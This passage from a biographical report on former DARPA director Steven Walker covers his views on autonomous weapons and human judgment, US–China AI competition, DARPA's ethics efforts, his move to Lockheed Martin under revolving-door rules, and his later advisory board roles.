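In March 2018, a reporter asked Walker whether non-governmental organizations that wanted to ban or strictly limit autonomous weapons had valid concerns. He did not answer directly. He said that the Pentagon had "a pretty clear" policy against putting a machine in charge of the lethal decision, that this was the right policy, and that every four-star general he had heard discuss it agreed. He did not think the policy held back innovation. DARPA continued to work on robots, although its Robotics Challenge had shown that they were far from able to carry out military missions on the ground. Walker was not sure that the country's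 rivals had the same policy.

The Pentagon's policy is less clear than he made it sound. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" for each case, and it does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Senior officials must approve many such weapons before development and again before use. A commander might therefore satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to release a weapon that finds its own target. Walker's statement that the United States would not put a machine in charge "in the end" could cover that arrangement, since a person decided to release the weapon. But many listeners would have taken him to mean that a person approves each attack.

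On May 1, 2019, a reporter at the Defense Writers Group asked Walker about the "man in the loop" once the military starts arming autonomous systems. He said that a person should still make the lethal decision, but that whether that person had to be on the ship, aircraft or vehicle was "still an open question". He added that Sea Hunter, DARPA's crewless ship, had many potential uses without weapons, such as dealing with mines.

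Pilots already fly armed drones from a distance, so moving the person off the vehicle is not radical in itself. It becomes a problem when the connection fails, and Walker warned in his 2017 testimony that adversaries were getting better at jamming American communications. If an enemy cuts the link, a remotely supervised weapon has to hold its fire or continue under earlier orders, which may reflect human judgment that is hours old. Walker also told the Hertz Foundation in July 2019 that he wanted human operators to stay involved "in situations that unfold at machine speeds", but a person who has a second or two to approve a machine's recommendation may be exercising very little judgment.

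He also told the foundation that people could not, and should not, trust "current AI systems" with matters of life and death. The word "current" leaves open whether he would trust a more reliable system, a possibility he had ruled out in 2017 by saying "always".

Supporters of a ban usually start with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. They doubt that a machine can make these judgments in chaotic conditions, and they ask who would be responsible if it killed the wrong people. Some also think a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Others fear that countries would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers.

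Walker's remarks support the first of these arguments. A system that fails when conditions change is poorly suited to telling a farmer from a fighter, and C4ISRNET noted the danger that a drone's software could mistake a rake for an AK-47. In 2019, Walker said that testing an autonomous system the way the military tests other equipment would take "almost an infinite number" of trials. If a weapon can't be tested properly, it is difficult to show in advance that it will comply with the law. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was looking for another way to test such systems.

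Opponents of a ban reply that rivals might ignore it, and Walker's uncertainty about rivals' policies gives that objection some support. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because the same drone can wait for a human decision or act without one, depending on its software. These practical objections are serious, but they do not resolve the doubts about reliability. Better testing might, although it would not satisfy people who object on principle.

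The dispute is still unsettled in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing to use more of the technology. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on September 30 to bring together and improve military drone operations. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating a command does not by itself take the lethal decision away from people, but what the military considers an "appropriate" level of judgment matters more as it uses more autonomous systems.

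### Competition with China

In March 2018, a reporter asked Walker which technologies the United States was falling behind in. He named biology as the one to watch, saying that China was building a large DNA database of its population, with fewer privacy laws to limit it, and was looking at American biotechnology start-ups and creating its own. On AI, he believed that "at least right now, we're not falling behind".

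This put him at odds with Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018. Schmidt had warned in November 2017 that China could quickly overtake the United States in AI. The Chinese government had announced that it wanted to lead the world in the field by 2030. Roll Call's *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts* (2018) presented Walker's remarks as a rebuttal of such warnings, but his remarks are milder in the transcript. When a reporter brought up a chief executive's claim that China was far ahead, Walker replied that he did not know exactly what the man had said, and that he himself had meant that the United States was investing heavily.

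Walker then listed DARPA's work, from its early support for the field in the 1960s to its research on third-wave AI, and said he would put the country's efforts up against anybody's. The list was evidence of American effort, but he didn't compare it with Chinese spending, researchers or results, so his answer could not show who was ahead. He was also defending his own agency's record. Still, he conceded that there was a case for a national approach to AI, which suggests he saw at least some competition.

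The two men were mostly talking about different periods, since Walker described the situation in early 2018 and Schmidt was warning about the years to come. A year later, Michael Brown, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that China and Russia were investing heavily in AI to dominate it, but that Russia was behind both the United States and China, as Cronk reported.

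In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The comparison covers only two data centers, and computing power is only one ingredient of AI. But the gap suggests that China had not overtaken the United States in every respect nine years after Schmidt's warning. It provides little evidence about whether Walker judged the balance correctly in 2018.

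### Ethics at DARPA

Walker spoke more modestly about DARPA's work on the ethics of AI, saying in May 2019 that the agency was "starting to dip our toe in that water". It had recently invited all its AI researchers to a colloquium that included a two-hour discussion of ethics led by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Walker called the session "one of the hits" of the event and said DARPA wanted to do more in the area.

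Highnam, sitting beside him, said that DARPA's biology office had a panel on ethics, law and scientific integrity for all its programs, in addition to the usual protections for human research subjects. The agency was trying to work out an equivalent for AI, but it was "not in place yet". Highnam was also uneasy about singling out one technology, since people can misuse cars and guns as well.

Three months later, Walker gave the Hertz Foundation a more favorable account. He said that independent ethical and legal experts advised many DARPA programs from their conception, and that the agency took "a similar approach" to AI and autonomy. He may have meant that DARPA tried to show the same care, or the agency may have made progress over the summer. But his examples of outside advice shaping research came from biology. For AI, he pointed to DARPA's technical work on trust and robustness, which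 can make a weapon more dependable but doesn't settle whether anyone should build it.

DARPA later appointed Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, as its first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications. She told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that plenty of people at DARPA were already thinking about such questions and that her appointment was meant to make the effort "a little bit more systematic".

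## Lockheed Martin and advisory posts since 2020

On January 13, 2020, three days after leaving DARPA, Walker became vice president and chief technology officer of Lockheed Martin, the world's largest defense contractor. The company had designed the hypersonic gliders for his Falcon program. It announced the hire on January 9, while he was still DARPA's director.

According to Reuters' *Lockheed Martin names Steven Walker as chief technology officer* (2020), Walker's DARPA work on hypersonic weapons and low-orbit satellites would help the company win contracts. Lockheed Martin had said the previous October that it expected $1 billion in sales from hypersonic weapons. Rod Makoske, its senior vice president for engineering and technology, explained the appointment in vaguer terms, saying Walker had led projects that were "both mission-focused and forward-thinking", quoted in Washington Technology's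 *Lockheed hires former DARPA chief as CTO* (2020).

### What the job covered

Walker succeeded Keoki Jackson, who became chief engineer after five years as chief technology officer. The Defense Science Board's official biography, *Steven H. Walker* (2024), lists his duties as technology strategy, internal research, the company's laboratories and "mission concept development", which broadly means working out how forces would use future equipment together. He was also the company's main contact with outside scientists and managed its partnerships with government, universities and other companies.

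Defense contractors call their internal research "independent research and development". A contractor chooses the projects and initially pays for them, but federal rules let it count reasonable costs as overhead on its government contracts, so taxpayers eventually cover part of the bill. Walker oversaw Lockheed's corporate projects, but his task in the business areas, the divisions that build the aircraft, missiles and satellites, was only to "coordinate certain" investments, according to a company statement quoted in *Lockheed taps former DARPA director to be CTO* (Censer, 2020). The divisions probably kept control of much of their own research.

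Lockheed Martin put its data and analytics organization under Jackson, and Makoske praised Jackson's record in AI. Walker had announced AI Next only 16 months earlier, but the company seems at first to have valued him more for things other than AI.

Particular decisions at Lockheed Martin are hard to trace to Walker. The clearest link is to a research partnership with the University of Notre Dame, where he had earned two of his degrees. The partnership began in November 2021 and focuses on areas such as hypersonic flight and wireless technology. Walker said it was speeding up innovation for national security and helping the company develop its future workforce. Notre Dame's account gives no budget and does not credit him with the idea.

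On a visit to the campus, Walker told students that much of his work was meant to deter adversaries by being "a lot more adaptive, agile, and surprising". He also highlighted innovations such as the device that collected rock and dust from the asteroid Bennu. Jim Harris, a Lockheed Martin engineer, had first tested the design with a plastic cup, an air compressor and the gravel in his driveway. The device predates Walker's time at the company, as NASA launched the spacecraft in 2016.

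The biographies also lack specific examples of his achievements at Lockheed Martin. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Steven H. Walker*, written for a 2021 conference, credits his organization with "shaping the next era of operational capability" but names no product or investment. Companies keep much of their research secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about how much he achieved.

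### Retirement and succession

Walker was still chief technology officer in 2024 and had left the post by June 23, 2025, when Craig Martell took it up. The exact date of Walker's retirement is unclear. Lockheed Martin (2025) did not mention him when it announced Martell's appointment. The newest official biography, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Steven Walker*, says only that he "recently retired" and is now an independent consultant to industry, universities and government.

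Lockheed Martin had already reorganized the level above the post. Makoske planned to retire, and on January 1, 2025, the company split his responsibilities between John Clark, who took technology and strategic innovation, and Tony DeSimone, who took engineering. Martell reports to Clark.

Martell, Walker's replacement, also came from the Pentagon, but he specialized in AI rather than hypersonic flight. He was the Pentagon's first chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, from 2022 to 2024. His work there included a strategy for adopting AI and a framework for AI ethics and safety, according to Washington Technology's *Lockheed hires former Pentagon AI lead as tech chief* (2025). Unlike Walker, he worked for another company, Cohesity, before joining Lockheed Martin. He had also led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

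Walker's online profiles at the National Academy of Engineering and the Council on Competitiveness (*Dr. Steve Walker*) are out of date and still give his Lockheed Martin title in the present tense. *2026 Tech Disruptors* (Defense News Index, 2026), an industry list, correctly names Martell as holder of that post.

### From funder to contractor

Lockheed Martin worked on many of the DARPA programs that Walker helped oversee as deputy director and director. It developed the anti-ship missile he mentioned in his 2017 Senate testimony. It was a contractor on both Tactical Boost Glide and HAWC, the scramjet missile program, and became the main contractor for OpFires, the ground-launched boost-glide program. Its helicopter company, Sikorsky, worked on a DARPA system that lets a computer do much of a flight crew's work. DARPA also paid Lockheed's rival Raytheon to work on both Tactical Boost Glide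 and HAWC, so these contracts do not show that the agency favored Lockheed.

US law does not generally stop a DARPA director from going to work for a contractor. It mostly limits what he may do there. The main statute, section 207 of the federal criminal code, has three restrictions that matter here:

- A former official may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract, or a similar matter between named parties, that he worked on "personally and substantially".
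- For two years, he may not do so on such matters that were under his official responsibility during his last year, even if he never touched them. For Walker, that would have covered DARPA's pending contracts until January 2022.
- For one year, a senior official may not contact his old department on someone else's behalf to seek official action on any subject.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018, Congress added a ban on lobbying the Pentagon. The ban lasts one or two years, depending on the official's rank, and also covers background work for other people's lobbying. A separate procurement law applies to officials who held certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million, such as managing the program or choosing the winner. It bars them from accepting pay from the contractor for a year afterward.

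Officials must also stay out of decisions that affect a company's finances once they start negotiating a job with it. This rule must have applied to Walker for some time, because Lockheed Martin announced his appointment before he left DARPA. Trade-press reports of the hire do not give the date the talks began.

Under the restrictions, Walker could still advise his new colleagues on technology and strategy from his first day, as long as he was not helping them prepare to lobby. Section 207 also exempts communications made solely to provide scientific or technical information, if they follow the agency's procedures. This is useful for someone whose job is to liaise with scientists, many of whom work for the government.

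The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the movement of officials to contractors was one of several "legal — but corrupting" practices, and asked Congress to close the remaining loopholes in the rules. In *Brass Parachutes*, POGO counted at least 380 high-ranking Pentagon officials and officers who had become lobbyists, directors, executives or consultants for defense contractors. A quarter of them (95) went to the five largest contractors, including Lockheed Martin.

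POGO's *The Pentagon's Revolving Door Keeps Spinning* (2022) identified 36 people who left the Pentagon for defense or related companies in 2021, based on limited public information. The contractors that hired former officials received more than $89.3 billion in Pentagon contract obligations that fiscal year. That figure reflects the companies' size, but doesn't measure how much of the business resulted from those hires.

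The critics mainly worry that former officials may get a hearing that other people would not, and that officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it while still in government. Rules limiting contact after officials leave government do little to prevent the second problem, which is also very hard to detect.

Defenders of such moves answer that the government needs engineers who know the field, and that fewer would join if they had to give up their careers afterward. A contractor may also build more useful equipment if its leaders know what the military needs. The recruitment argument applies better to DARPA's short-term program managers than to Walker, who had made his career in government. The stronger defense in his case is that few people have his experience with hypersonic flight.

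There is no known criticism of Walker by name over this move, or any known accusation that he broke a rule. In 2022, after hiring him, Lockheed Martin lost the Air Force competition to build HACM, the scramjet missile that followed HAWC, to Raytheon. One loss does not show that he had no influence, but it suggests that hiring him did not guarantee the company's success in the field he knew best.

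### Honors and board seats

The National Academy of Engineering elected Walker a member in February 2020, a month after he joined Lockheed Martin. The citation, which Fallon quoted for Notre Dame's College of Engineering, honors his earlier "leadership of national security R&D" at DARPA and the Air Force.

AIAA gave him its Hap Arnold Award for Excellence in Aeronautical Management in 2014 and its Hypersonics Systems and Technology Award in 2021. He was already a fellow of the institute and is now an honorary fellow. His government honors include the Presidential Rank Award, which goes to senior career officials, and the Defense Department's Distinguished Civilian Service medal. Notre Dame gave him its Distinguished Graduate Alumni Award in 2018, and he sits on the university's Graduate Studies and Research Council.

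Walker is a director of three organizations that do or manage research for the government: SRI International, a nonprofit research institute; Applied Research Associates, an engineering company; and Advanced Technology International (ATI), which runs research collaborations among companies and universities. ATI's profile of him describes his Lockheed Martin duties in the past tense but doesn't cover his work as a director.

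In 2024, while still at Lockheed Martin, Walker also advised the Pentagon as a member of the Defense Science Board, a 70-year-old body that wrote technical studies for military leaders and Congress. On January 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved merging the board with the Defense Innovation Board, which had brought in business leaders since 2016 to suggest better ways of working. The War Department (2026), the administration's current name for the Defense Department, said the merger would replace "indecisive overlapping groups" with a faster one.

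The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board lists Walker as one of its 18 members. The others include Victoria Coleman, who led DARPA after him, and Bradford Tousley, a former head of TTO. Milan Nikolich is the chair.

The Science, Technology and Innovation Board studies problems that the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or the head of research and engineering assigns to it in writing. Its recommendations are not binding. Under its charter, filed on February 25, 2026, the board may have up to 40 members and expects to meet about four times a year, at an annual cost of about $7 million. Members receive travel expenses but no pay. The board will expire after two years unless the department renews it.

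The charter also requires members to use their own judgment and take part "free from conflicts of interest", and it bars the board from advising on individual procurements. The board can still recommend policies that affect the whole industry, including the organizations whose boards Walker sits on.

The board's main documented task in 2026 is to consider whether the missile test site and Army garrison on Kwajalein Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, should join the Major Range and Test Facility Base, a group of sites that the Pentagon maintains as national assets for testing weapons. Congress raised the question in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. The HTV-2 gliders, which Walker worked on, were supposed to end their flights near Kwajalein.

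The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) announced a three-day meeting on the question in Huntsville, Alabama, in May. A second department notice announced another for July 14 to 16 in Arlington, Virginia, where members were to vote on the finished study. Both meetings were closed because the material was classified. The notices do not list attendees, so Walker's part in the study is unknown.

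The board's website also lists recent studies on generative AI, cyber warfare, biotechnology and commercial space systems. The two older boards may have produced some of these, since the new one had only just begun.

In Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), a former senior defense official criticized the merged board, saying that its members were all white and mostly men and that this would hurt its credibility with the public. The official also wanted it to examine every aspect of AI, including ethics. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but the department's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them and instead calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of the AI systems the department buys.

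Another former official worried less about policy language than about testing, and argued that bad software would not spread through the military as long as testing standards stayed high. In May 2025 the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees the services' testing by about half, but the official thought the services could make up for that because they do the first tests themselves and have the most reason to protect their own people.
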